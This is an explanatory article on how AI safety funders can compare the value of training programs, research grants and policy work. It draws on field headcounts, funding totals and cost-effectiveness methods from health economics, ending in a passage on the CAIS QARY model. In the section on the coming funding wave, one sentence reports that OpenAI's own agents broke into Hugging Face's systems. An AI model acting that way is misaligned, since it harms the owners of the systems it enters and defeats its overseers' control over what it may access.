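# How to value one more alignment researcher when choosing between training programs, research grants and policy work

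## The choice a safety funder faces

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers the security of AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, and the laws and institutions that govern the technology. Some alignment researchers study the inner workings of trained models to learn how they produce their outputs (interpretability). Others look for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer fully check, or build safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its users (AI control). AI companies employ some of these researchers. Foundations, wealthy individuals and governments fund many of the others, mostly because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and too few people are trying to prevent one.

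Someone with a million dollars to give to AI safety could train new researchers, support existing ones, or pay for policy work, among other things. Choosing between these requires at least a rough idea of what one more alignment researcher is worth and what the same money would do elsewhere.

### What each option buys

A training program is usually a fellowship, in which a newcomer spends some months on a project under an experienced mentor, alongside other fellows. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives MATS and GovAI as examples, the first best known for technical research and the second for governance. Not every fellow does research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers and investigate grants with their mentor. BlueDot Impact's courses are a lighter form of training.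 In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). In all these cases the funder is paying to make someone better at safety work or more likely to do it, but somebody still has to hire that person.

A research grant pays for the work itself, including salaries, computing power and sometimes a whole organisation. The Transformative AI Fund, which backs individuals and small projects, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab known for its work on AI control. Some of this money adds no researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages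 the groups it supports to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for top talent, so a grant may instead make existing staff more productive or keep them from leaving.

Policy work covers think tanks, advice to governments and advocacy. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited projects in technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. The most political work faces organised opposition. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the election committee Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, and set out to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026, committees on the safety side had also become a major source of election money. The effect of a dollar spent on advocacy therefore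 depends partly on how much opponents spend, which is mostly not true of interpretability research.

Training programs, research grants and policy work overlap. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI development, received a $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving in 2026, and that grant could count as either research or policy. 80,000 Hours points out that a professor on a research grant may also train dozens of students.

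### The field in people and money

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, according to McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The analysis adds up estimated staff at every safety organisation McAleese could find, with 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 organisations that work on governance, policy or advocacy. 80,000 Hours also gives a figure of over a thousand for 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. McAleese's fitted growth rates are 21 percent a year for technical organisations and about 30 percent for the others. If those rates held for another year, the field would have nearly 1,400 people in 2026. A comment under *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses a round figure of 2,000.

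Readers of McAleese's count found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that it listed 10 technical staff at the centre rather than about 18, and that it missed many academics and Chinese institutes. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. The total of 604 also covers more than alignment researchers, since it includes 20 people at MATS, 18 at Constellation (which provides shared offices and runs programs) and the staff of several AI security firms. Numbers for the large AI companies are even less reliable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Together, these sources seem to support an estimate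 of several hundred alignment researchers in a safety field of one to two thousand, but nothing more exact.

The rows of Manifund's funding table add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some dollars twice, because one funder gives to another that passes the money on, and they exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The table has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, which gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Its 2026 figure for the OpenAI Foundation, $250 million, is an estimate based on the foundation's general announcements, because the foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. Manifund also warns that in Trace, its database of donations, the totals for funds that do not report are its own best guesses.

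Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the 2025 total, or about 72 percent, most of it from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving itself gives a lower figure for that year, $351 million, but for a narrower set of work (technical safety, security and the training of new people), and says that a shortage of grantmaking staff now limits it more than anything else. The other funders come in several kinds:

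- Advisers such as Longview Philanthropy recommend grants to rich donors.
- The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in an AI company.
- Pooled funds, Astralis among them, combine the money of many donors, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a panel of recommenders advise two.
- On Manifund's own platform, individuals with a budget ("regrantors") make small, fast grants on their own judgement.
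- Governments take part as well. AI Forge, a joint program of two US agencies, pays for university research on interpretability and control.

This variety matters to a donor because a project that one funder turns down may find another.

### Four ideas the comparison needs

Dividing the 2025 money by the 2025 head count gives an average of a little over $500,000 per person. This average isn't very meaningful, because the head count includes company and government staff whose pay is missing from the money. A funder deciding on the next grant needs the *marginal* value, the value of adding one more unit. Suppose ten researchers at a lab produce twenty useful results a year, and an eleventh would bring the total to twenty-one. The average is about two results each, but the eleventh researcher adds one, perhaps because the senior staff have less time for everybody. The marginal value can also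 be higher than the average. If the eleventh person is a good research manager, the total might rise to twenty-five.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a grant or a person and what would have happened without them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. Many of them would have entered the field anyway, so BlueDot can't be credited with all 1,000 careers. If the courses made each person 10 percent likelier to join, about 909 out of 1,000 would have joined without them, and the courses account for the other 91. Nobody has measured the 10 percent, which is only an illustration, but the estimate depends almost entirely on it. At 30 percent the courses would account for about 230 careers, and at 1 percent about 10.

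The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. If a million dollars would produce six extra years of research through a fellowship and five through research grants, the fellowship's opportunity cost is five years and the gain from choosing it is one. A mentor who gives fellows one day a week also gives up a day of research, an opportunity cost that the fellowship's budget may not show.

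*Expected value* is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 2 percent chance of producing something worth 100 units and a 98 percent chance of producing nothing has an expected value of 2 units. A safe grant that always produces 1.5 units is worth less by this measure, even though the risky one fails 49 times in 50. A funder who makes many such risky grants can accept the failures, but one who makes only three will probably see no success and will learn very little from that.

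### Why the options resist comparison

Results arrive late, and only a few grants produce most of them. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an interpretability group. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove a program's value because giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few successes make up for many failures. I think this argument is at least incomplete, because it also has to account for everything the program spent and the chance that another donor would have started Timaeus. The result, after about three years, was also a larger grant, which is evidence that another funder was impressed but doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

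Funders can't directly measure how much a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves no record of what prevented it, and funders can't observe what would have happened without the grant. They rely instead on proxies such as papers, hires, laws passed or money moved, and Coefficient Giving calls its own dollar totals a proxy. People also disagree about whether the work helps or harms. The comment that put the field at 2,000 people also says that some of their work will probably do net harm, and that people disagree about whose. 80,000 Hours mentions critics who believe the field has so far done more harm than good, for instance by advertising the economic potential of AI and so speeding up its development.

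The three options also produce results that have no common unit. A fellowship produces a researcher, who may stay in the field for decades or leave within a year. A research grant produces findings, which anyone can use once they are public. Policy work may produce a rule that binds every company at once, or a bill that fails but still has an effect. According to 80,000 Hours, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed, probably gave many policymakers their first exposure to the subject.

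### From dollars to risk

A funder can compare the options by estimating separately how many people or projects the money buys, how good they are, how much of their work displaces work that would have happened anyway, how soon the work gets done, and how much it affects risk. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic for a million dollars.

| Step | Training program | Research grant |
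|---|---|---|
| Research years bought | 5 | 3.3 |
| Adjusted for quality | 4 (× 0.8) | 5 (× 1.5) |
| Less what would have happened anyway | 2 (× 0.5) | 2 (× 0.4) |
| Adjusted for timing | 1.4 (× 0.7) | 2 (× 1) |

The training program buys more years than the grant but has a lower result, because its researchers are less experienced and start later. But the grant's result is only about 1.4 times as high. If other funders would have covered 80 percent of the grant instead of 60, its result would drop from 2 to 1, below the training program's. Errors also multiply, so if four estimates were each off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of sixteen.

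The last step, estimating the effect on risk, is the most uncertain, but it may not matter when comparing these two options. If both produce the same kind of research, each adjusted year reduces risk by the same unknown amount, which cancels when a funder divides one result by the other. This does not work for policy, because a campaign for a law has no research years to put in the first row. The funder has to estimate the chance that the campaign changes the outcome and how much risk the law would remove, and also needs a figure for how much a year of research reduces that risk.

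## Cost-effectiveness methods from health economics and philanthropy

Health services had to compare different kinds of results long before AI safety funders did. A hip replacement lets someone walk without pain, a cancer drug may add eight months of life, and no budget covers every treatment that works. Health economists therefore developed a common unit and rules for deciding when a treatment costs too much. Charity evaluators later built related methods, usually with poorer data. Much of this is useful for valuing an alignment researcher, although parts depend on evidence that AI safety doesn't have.

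### The quality-adjusted life year

The standard unit in health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Researchers give each state of health a weight, where 1 means full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. They then multiply the weight by the time a person spends in that state. In an example from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), a policy that gives two people an extra year each at 50 percent quality is worth one QALY. A treatment that raises one patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years is also worth one QALY.

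Once a government puts a price on a QALY, it can compare health gains with ordinary costs. The British health department did this in November 2024, when deciding whether to raise the legal age for buying tobacco. It used £70,000 per QALY, the figure in the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, and valued the health gains from fewer people taking up smoking at £417 million, or roughly 6,000 QALYs.

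### Extra cost and extra effect

An evaluation compares a new treatment with whatever patients would otherwise receive. Suppose the existing treatment costs £10,000 per patient and yields four QALYs, while a new one costs £30,000 and yields five. The *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* is the extra cost divided by the extra effect, which here is £20,000 per QALY. Dividing the new treatment's whole cost by its whole effect would give £6,000 per QALY, but that figure is misleadingly low because patients would have had four of the five QALYs anyway.

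To decide whether £20,000 is a good price, the health service needs a threshold, the most it will pay for one more QALY. YHEC's *Net monetary benefit* (2016) defines the *net monetary benefit* as the extra benefit times the threshold, minus the extra cost. With a threshold of £25,000, the new treatment has a net benefit of £25,000 − £20,000 = £5,000 per patient, so it is worth buying. Dividing by the threshold converts this to a net health benefit of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 QALYs.

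For a treatment that costs more and does more, the net benefit is positive exactly when the cost-effectiveness ratio is below the threshold. For other treatments, the ratio can mislead. A treatment that saves £20,000 and loses one QALY has the same ratio as one that costs £20,000 and gains one QALY, but for the first treatment a higher ratio would be better. When the extra effect might be close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value, which makes its confidence intervals hard to interpret. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, proposed using net benefit partly to avoid such problems.

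The same mistake is possible in AI safety. A $1 million fellowship with an even chance of adding ten researchers or only one would cost either $100,000 or $1 million per researcher, which averages to $550,000. But the expected number of researchers is 5.5, or about $182,000 each. A funder who makes many such grants will pay close to $182,000 per researcher.

### What the threshold stands for

The Office of Health Economics in London (OHE 2020) distinguishes two ways to set a threshold. One starts from what society is willing to pay for a QALY and treats the health budget as flexible. The other takes the budget as given, so money for a new treatment has to come from other patients' care. The threshold is then the cut in spending that would cause those patients to lose one QALY.

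NICE, which decides which medicines the NHS in England should fund, used a cost-effectiveness threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for over twenty years. In 2026 the government raised it to between £25,000 and £35,000. NICE already recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates, and it expects the change to let it approve three to five more medicines a year. For ultra-rare diseases, it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

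Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care ...*, tried to measure how much health the NHS loses when it diverts money from existing care. At the time, local bodies called primary care trusts controlled much of its spending, and some had more to spend than others. Claxton and colleagues estimated how the size of a trust's total budget affected its spending in each of 23 categories of care, and how spending in a category affected deaths from the diseases in it. They then converted deaths into life years and QALYs. Their central estimate was that the NHS loses one QALY for every £12,936 diverted from existing care.

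This figure reverses the decision in the example above:

| | Threshold of £25,000 | Threshold of £12,936 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one extra QALY | £25,000 | £12,936 |
| Extra cost | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Net monetary benefit | £5,000 | −£7,064 |
| Net health benefit | 0.2 QALYs | −0.55 QALYs |

If Claxton and colleagues are right, each patient on the new treatment gains one QALY while other patients lose about 1.55. Those other patients get less attention partly because nobody knows who they are.

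Claxton and colleagues estimated an 89 percent probability that the true cost per QALY is below £20,000, and a 97 percent probability that it is below £30,000. Those percentages reflect uncertainty about the inputs. Uncertainty about the form of the model (structural uncertainty) is harder to express as a probability, though they thought it made £12,936 more likely to be too high than too low. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists other estimates from the same core group of researchers, which range from £5,000 to £18,317. Critics at OHE accept that the threshold should equal the spending cut that causes the loss of one QALY, but argue that the £12,936 estimate has serious problems.

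Vallejo‑Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost‑Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, point out that NICE's original range came from deliberation, with no empirical basis, and that the government recently raised it under pressure from the United States and drug companies. They cite an estimate that the drugs the NHS funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs, because they displaced care that would have done more good. They also cite a projection that spending another £1 billion a year on new medicines would lose nearly 120,000 QALYs, or one for about every £8,400 spent.

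OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, by contrast, argues that the threshold should be set by elected ministers, who may want to attract drug research or support economic growth as well as improve health. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Society's willingness to pay matters a great deal if ministers increase the NHS budget to cover the extra medicines. Otherwise, other patients lose care, regardless of what ministers hoped to achieve.

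The British government uses both kinds of figure. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports that the health department's impact assessments assume £15,000 of NHS spending produces one QALY. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000, so a pound inside the NHS budget does as much good as £4.67 outside it. Similarly, a dollar that a donor has already set aside for AI safety can be worth more than an ordinary dollar, because it could otherwise pay for another safety project.

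Averages are a poor guide here as well. *Beyond the Margin* (2026) puts the average cost of a QALY from English health spending at between £30,300 and £44,150, two to three times Claxton and colleagues' marginal figure before adjusting for inflation. The average would be lower than the marginal figure if the first pounds did the most good, but the NHS also spends heavily on the dignity and welfare of people who can gain few QALYs, and some of its spending may be inefficient.

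### What medical research returned

Valuing research is harder than valuing a treatment, because the results take years to reach patients and usually build on work from many countries. The nearest precedent for valuing alignment research is a series of British studies that began with *Medical Research: What's it worth?* in 2008. After the last paper in the series, Grant and Buxton looked back on it in *Economic returns to medical research funding* (2018).

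Earlier studies in the United States and Australia had worked from the top down, valuing the whole improvement in a population's health and attributing an assumed share of it to research. But rising living standards also lengthen lives, and the method provides no way to determine how much of the gain to subtract for that. One Australian study did not account for the delay between research and benefit. In the United States, a lobby group called Funding First advertised "Exceptional Returns" that went well beyond the academic papers behind them.

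The British studies worked from the bottom up, one area of disease at a time:

1. They added up what the government and charities had spent on research in the area.
2. They listed the main treatments and estimated the QALYs that patients in the UK gained from them, valued each QALY at £25,000 and subtracted the cost of delivering the treatments.
3. They credited UK research with part of this net benefit, between 17 and 30 percent depending on the disease.
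4. They estimated the average delay between the research and the benefit at 15 to 17 years.
5. They calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which costs and benefits are equal in present value.

The return was 9 percent a year for cardiovascular research, 10 percent for cancer and 7 percent for musculoskeletal disease. These returns depend heavily on steps 3 and 4. If £1 of research produced all its benefit 17 years later, a 9 percent return would make that benefit worth 1.09^17, or about £4.33. If only half as much of the benefit were credited to UK research, it would be worth £2.16 and the return would be 4.6 percent. If the full £4.33 arrived after ten years, the return would be nearly 16 percent.

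A further study of effects on the wider economy found that an extra £1 of public spending on medical research was associated with an extra £0.99 of private research spending in the UK. Other work had estimated that private research returns about 50 percent a year to society. Combining the two gave a return of 15 to 18 percent a year in national income. Grant and Buxton think it reasonable to add this to the health gains, for a total return of about 25 percent a year.

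These rates don't show what an additional researcher is worth. As Grant and Buxton say, the health returns are averages over past spending, and the next pound spent may return more or less. The delay is unlikely to apply to alignment research, since an AI company can adopt a new training method without the trials and approvals that a new drug needs. But the problem of credit does apply. If a safeguard in 2030 combines ideas from five research groups, a funder who paid for one group can't count the whole benefit. The British figures suggest how large the correction might be, since about three quarters of the health gains in the UK came from research done abroad.

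### GiveWell's benchmark

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities mainly in global health, compares programs against a benchmark of giving cash to very poor households. Its analysts estimate what it costs to reach each person and take the effect from trials where they can. They reduce that effect where they doubt the trial's results would hold elsewhere, and they allow for money that governments or other donors would have spent anyway. They then put the outcomes on one scale using moral weights, which express how much GiveWell values averting a death relative to raising income.

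If $1,000 in cash produces 3 units of value on this scale and $1,000 of bednets produces 30, the bednets are ten times as good as cash. This multiple is often more reliable than either estimate, because an error that changes both by the same factor cancels out. An error in the moral weights doesn't cancel if one program mostly saves lives and the other mostly raises incomes.

Coefficient Giving uses a related scale. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, it aims for grants that help people at least 2,000 times as much per dollar as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who lives on $500 a year as to someone who earns $50,000. A grant that just meets the target would then do 20 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to people who live on $500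 a year.

The bar applies to Coefficient Giving's work in general, and its AI safety staff can't calculate such a multiple with much confidence. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grantmaking as less quantitative than grantmaking in other fields. Grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, instinct, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They save rough calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will come to a conference or whether a bill will pass.

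### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders also need to choose between whole problems before they look at projects. Many effective-altruist organisations use three factors for this. *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve part of the problem. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve, and *neglectedness* is how large an increase an extra dollar represents. When each factor has the right units, their product is the value of an extra dollar:

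(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

The two middle quantities cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It helps only if the three factors are easier to estimate than the value of the extra dollar.

Neglectedness is usually the easiest factor to estimate. Manifund's table implies about $566 million of AI safety funding in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, so an extra $1 million would have increased funding by 0.18 percent in 2025 but only 0.05 percent in 2026. If nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would have been worth about 70 percent less in 2026 than in 2025.

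In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on its view that more capable AI had increased the returns to technical safety work. Better models make this work more tractable by giving researchers more realistic systems to study and better tools for studying them. An extra dollar could therefore have kept most of its value, or even gained some, even as the field's budget tripled.

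To argue that AI safety is neglected, Coefficient Giving compares it with climate change. Philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates is about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. An extra dollar was therefore a proportional increase about 20 times larger for AI safety than for climate. A donor still needs to judge the importance and tractability of each problem, and the comparison leaves out governments and companies, which spend far more than philanthropists on climate and also pay for much AI safety research.

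### Hits-based giving

GiveWell's approach suits programs with a track record. Holden Karnofsky set out a different approach for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*. He compared a philanthropist to a venture capitalist, who expects most investments to fail and makes money from the few that succeed enormously. He argued that such a funder shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts, because projects that have all three can often find money elsewhere. Both the essay and 80,000 Hours give as examples the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

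MATS is the usual example in AI safety. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, on the program's history. The first grant, in 2019, was $250,000, when MATS was a side project by some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people per cohort, accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

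Suppose a project's success would be worth $50 million to the funder, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone else would have paid for the project anyway. A $250,000 grant then breaks even on average if the project has a 1 percent chance of success, since 0.01 × 0.5 × $50 million is $250,000. At 2 percent, the expected return is twice the grant's cost.

A funder can hardly tell a 1 percent chance of success from zero. Someone who makes 50 independent grants with a 1 percent chance each has a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes, which is also what a funder with no talent for picking projects would see. Looking back at MATS doesn't help much either, because a fair test, as with Timaeus, would count every early grant of that kind, including the ones nobody remembers, and that is difficult for outsiders. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving,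 says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. Funders could at least write down the chance of success before each grant and later publish the results for the whole group.

### How new money changes a researcher's price

A funder's bar is the cost-effectiveness of the least cost-effective grant it makes. Suppose a funder can choose among five projects that cost $1 million each and would reduce risk by 100, 80, 60, 40 and 25 units. With $3 million it pays for the best three, and its bar is 60 units per million dollars. With $5 million it pays for all five, and the bar drops to 25.

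If a researcher's work for a year would reduce risk by 12 units, a funder using the higher bar should pay no more than $200,000 for it, because it could get the same reduction elsewhere for that amount. At the lower bar, the same reduction would cost $480,000 elsewhere, so the limit rises to $480,000. The work does the same good in both cases, but its dollar value more than doubles because the funder's money achieves less elsewhere.

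This is the inverse of the displacement threshold from health economics, measured in units per dollar instead of pounds per QALY. It explains why an estimate of a researcher's value in dollars goes out of date as soon as funding changes. New money can also raise costs. Vallejo‑Torres and colleagues warn that a higher NICE threshold lets drug companies charge more for medicines they would have sold for less. AI safety organisations with more money could likewise bid up salaries for the same few people.

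Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. As recently as 2017, donors had given about $9 million to the entire field, by 80,000 Hours' count. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Much more funding may follow as AI companies, whose founders and employees include many people who worry about AI risk, list on the stock market. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give between $37 billion and $100 billion a year. Anthropic has since gone public, on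 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever.

Both forecasts cover charitable giving of every kind. If 1 percent of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year, which it could probably absorb without lowering its funding bar much. At 10 percent it would gain $4 billion, more than double Manifund's total for 2026. The money also depends on the share prices of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise, so a fall in AI shares could cut the budget for outside scrutiny. Stan points to Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate OpenAI's own agents after they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

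Different funders can also have different bars at the same time. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said that it could usually recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. It gave several reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some good projects. Some conservative policy groups, for instance, may not be a good fit for it.
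- Policy groups gain credibility from suitable donors. A group that works on European policy does better with European money.
- Many organisations want only a minority of their budget to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another.

If a year of research is worth $400,000 to Good Ventures, a donor with such opportunities should pay only $80,000 to $200,000 for it, because the donor's money could do more elsewhere. The reasons given for policy work are convincing, so a new donor may do better to support it and leave research to Good Ventures. The multiplier deserves more caution, because Coefficient Giving published it while trying to attract donors, without showing the calculation, and before most of the growth in 2026. The matching argument can also lead to double counting if the new donor and Good Ventures both take credit for the same two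 dollars.

So far, a shortage of grantmakers and good proposals may be holding the field back more than a shortage of money. Hazell estimates, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. Manifund's total for 2026, divided among them, is $31 million to $62 million each. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that Coefficient Giving closed a request for proposals to free staff for finding founders and planning new projects. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see.

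When a funder is short of staff time, the best grant may not be the one that does the most per dollar. For example, one $1 million grant might reduce risk by 60 units but take 100 hours to investigate, while another reduces it by 50 units and takes 20 hours. A funder short of money should choose the first, but one short of staff gets more per hour from the second (2.5 units, compared with 0.6). A shortage of staff time therefore favours large grants to organisations that the funder already knows. It may also favour training programs, because a single grant decision lets a program choose and supervise dozens of people whom the funder would otherwise have to investigate separately.

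It also means that more money doesn't lower the bar straight away. If Coefficient Giving has $200 million that its staff can't spend this year, another $100 million will mostly go unspent too. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A researcher who could also judge grants well might then do more good as a grantmaker, and Hazell suggests that people with the right background consider doing so.

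### What carries over to AI safety

Incremental reasoning carries over with little change. MATS's 80 percent figure has the same flaw as the £6,000 per QALY in the earlier example, because both include outcomes that would have happened anyway.

The displacement threshold applies to AI safety in principle, but nobody can measure it there as Claxton and colleagues did in health care. They had many local trusts with different budgets, and they could count deaths. AI safety has a handful of large funders and no equivalent of a death rate. The best substitute is probably for a funder to compare a new proposal with the weakest grants it recently approved and the strongest it turned down. This comparison depends on judgement, but so did NICE's original range, and a funder can revise its standard every few months.

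AI safety funders can't rely on trial evidence the way GiveWell does. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and used to work at GiveWell, notes that one study of the kind GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. Most of the AI safety field is younger than that. A fellowship could in principle choose at random among its borderline applicants, then follow both those it accepted and those it rejected. This would test whether the fellowship produces more researchers, but not whether the extra researchers make anyone safer.

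Alignment research also lacks a validated unit of outcome. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) can draw on repeatable surveys of how people would trade a year in pain against a shorter life in good health, but nobody can observe a small reduction in the probability of a catastrophe. The quality-adjusted research year borrows the QALY's form but measures the work done rather than what it achieves.

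### Should there be a GiveWell for AI safety?

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety organisations, such as how much a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who builds models of this kind, replied that nobody does so with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An analyst would have to make up many of the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and small changes would produce very different results. The closest attempt named in the discussion was a set of models by Nuño Sempere from 2021.

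Zabel gave further reasons for doubt. Estimates soon go out of date, because research areas such as interpretability can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its influence after an election. Probably fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results than in global health. Donors also disagree about basic ethical questions, such as how much weight to give people who don't exist yet.

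Some of the obstacles are social. A member of Manifund's staff pointed out that few people can do this analysis well, that publishing criticism is unpleasant in a field where everyone knows each other, and that Coefficient Giving and Longview have little to gain from it because they will get their funding either way. These are good explanations of why the estimates don't exist, but outsiders still need them, because a donor who can't see the large funders' analyses has to trust their judgement or rely on gossip.

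Dickens thinks people should do more to quantify their views, and the discussion contained a small example of why. He linked to a rough model that compared a test of how AI systems treat animals with conventional animal advocacy. About two hours later, someone who knew the project replied that it had cost around a tenth of what the model assumed. The model's other inputs were still mostly guesses, but publishing the assumed cost made it easy to correct, which would not have been possible if Dickens had only said that the test seemed promising.

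Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested a more modest format in which the analyst states a set of assumptions about AI and estimates what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years and someone who expects it in thirty could each look up the estimate that fits their view. This seems more workable than a single ranking because it leaves the largest disagreements to the reader and limits the analyst to questions that evidence can help answer. Comparing projects within one kind of work is also easier because they share many of the unknowns. Longview already uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year. Manifund has published an analysis of AI safety channels on YouTube, but as of April 2026 it had no others in progress.

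## Counting quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned and published a model that is the fullest early attempt to compare programs that bring people into AI safety research. The modellers measured each program's benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The model had been out for two years when people answered Trazzi, but none of them mentioned it.

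### The unit and its formula

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as a year of full-time work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. In this definition, the scientist works at peak productivity, does all of the work now and stays in AI. The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling a model with specially designed inputs.

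Other work counts for more or less than this standard year. The modellers multiply seven factors at each point in a career and add up the results over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying) dt

- Labour is the share of a full working year (2,000 hours) that the person spends on research.
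- Scientist-equivalence depends on the person's job. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
- Ability is relative to the average machine learning researcher.
- Relevance is relative to adversarial robustness, and CAIS's own views determine the ratings.
- Productivity is relative to the person's own peak.
- The time discount makes research worth 20 percent less for each year of delay.
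- The last factor is the probability that the person still works in AI.

The weights for job, ability and relevance are exchange rates. If a researcher has an ability of 10, the modellers would give up ten hours of an average researcher's time for one hour of theirs, all else equal. Because the factors multiply, a professor who spends a year at peak productivity on a topic rated 0.5 produces 5 QARYs, but even a more brilliant professor would produce none on a topic rated zero.

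A program's benefit is its expected counterfactual impact in QARYs. Dividing that by the cost in millions of dollars gives its cost-effectiveness.

The modellers start with a deliberately simple example. A program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years, and any who become scientists work until year 60, which makes 58 years of research. The program leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something with no relevance to safety. Each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and all ten are worth 11.6. Since the program costs $200,000, that is 58 QARYs per $1 million. That amount would pay for 50 students, one of whom, on average, would become a scientist and work for 58 years.

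In this example, the program's whole benefit comes from changing which topics people research, since it doesn't make anyone more likely to become a scientist. The modellers assume that the change lasts for an entire career.

### A stipend program, step by step

The real programs are more complicated, so the modellers replace the simple assumptions a few at a time. One program has a budget of $50,000 and pays stipends to undergraduates who have found a research project in machine learning safety.

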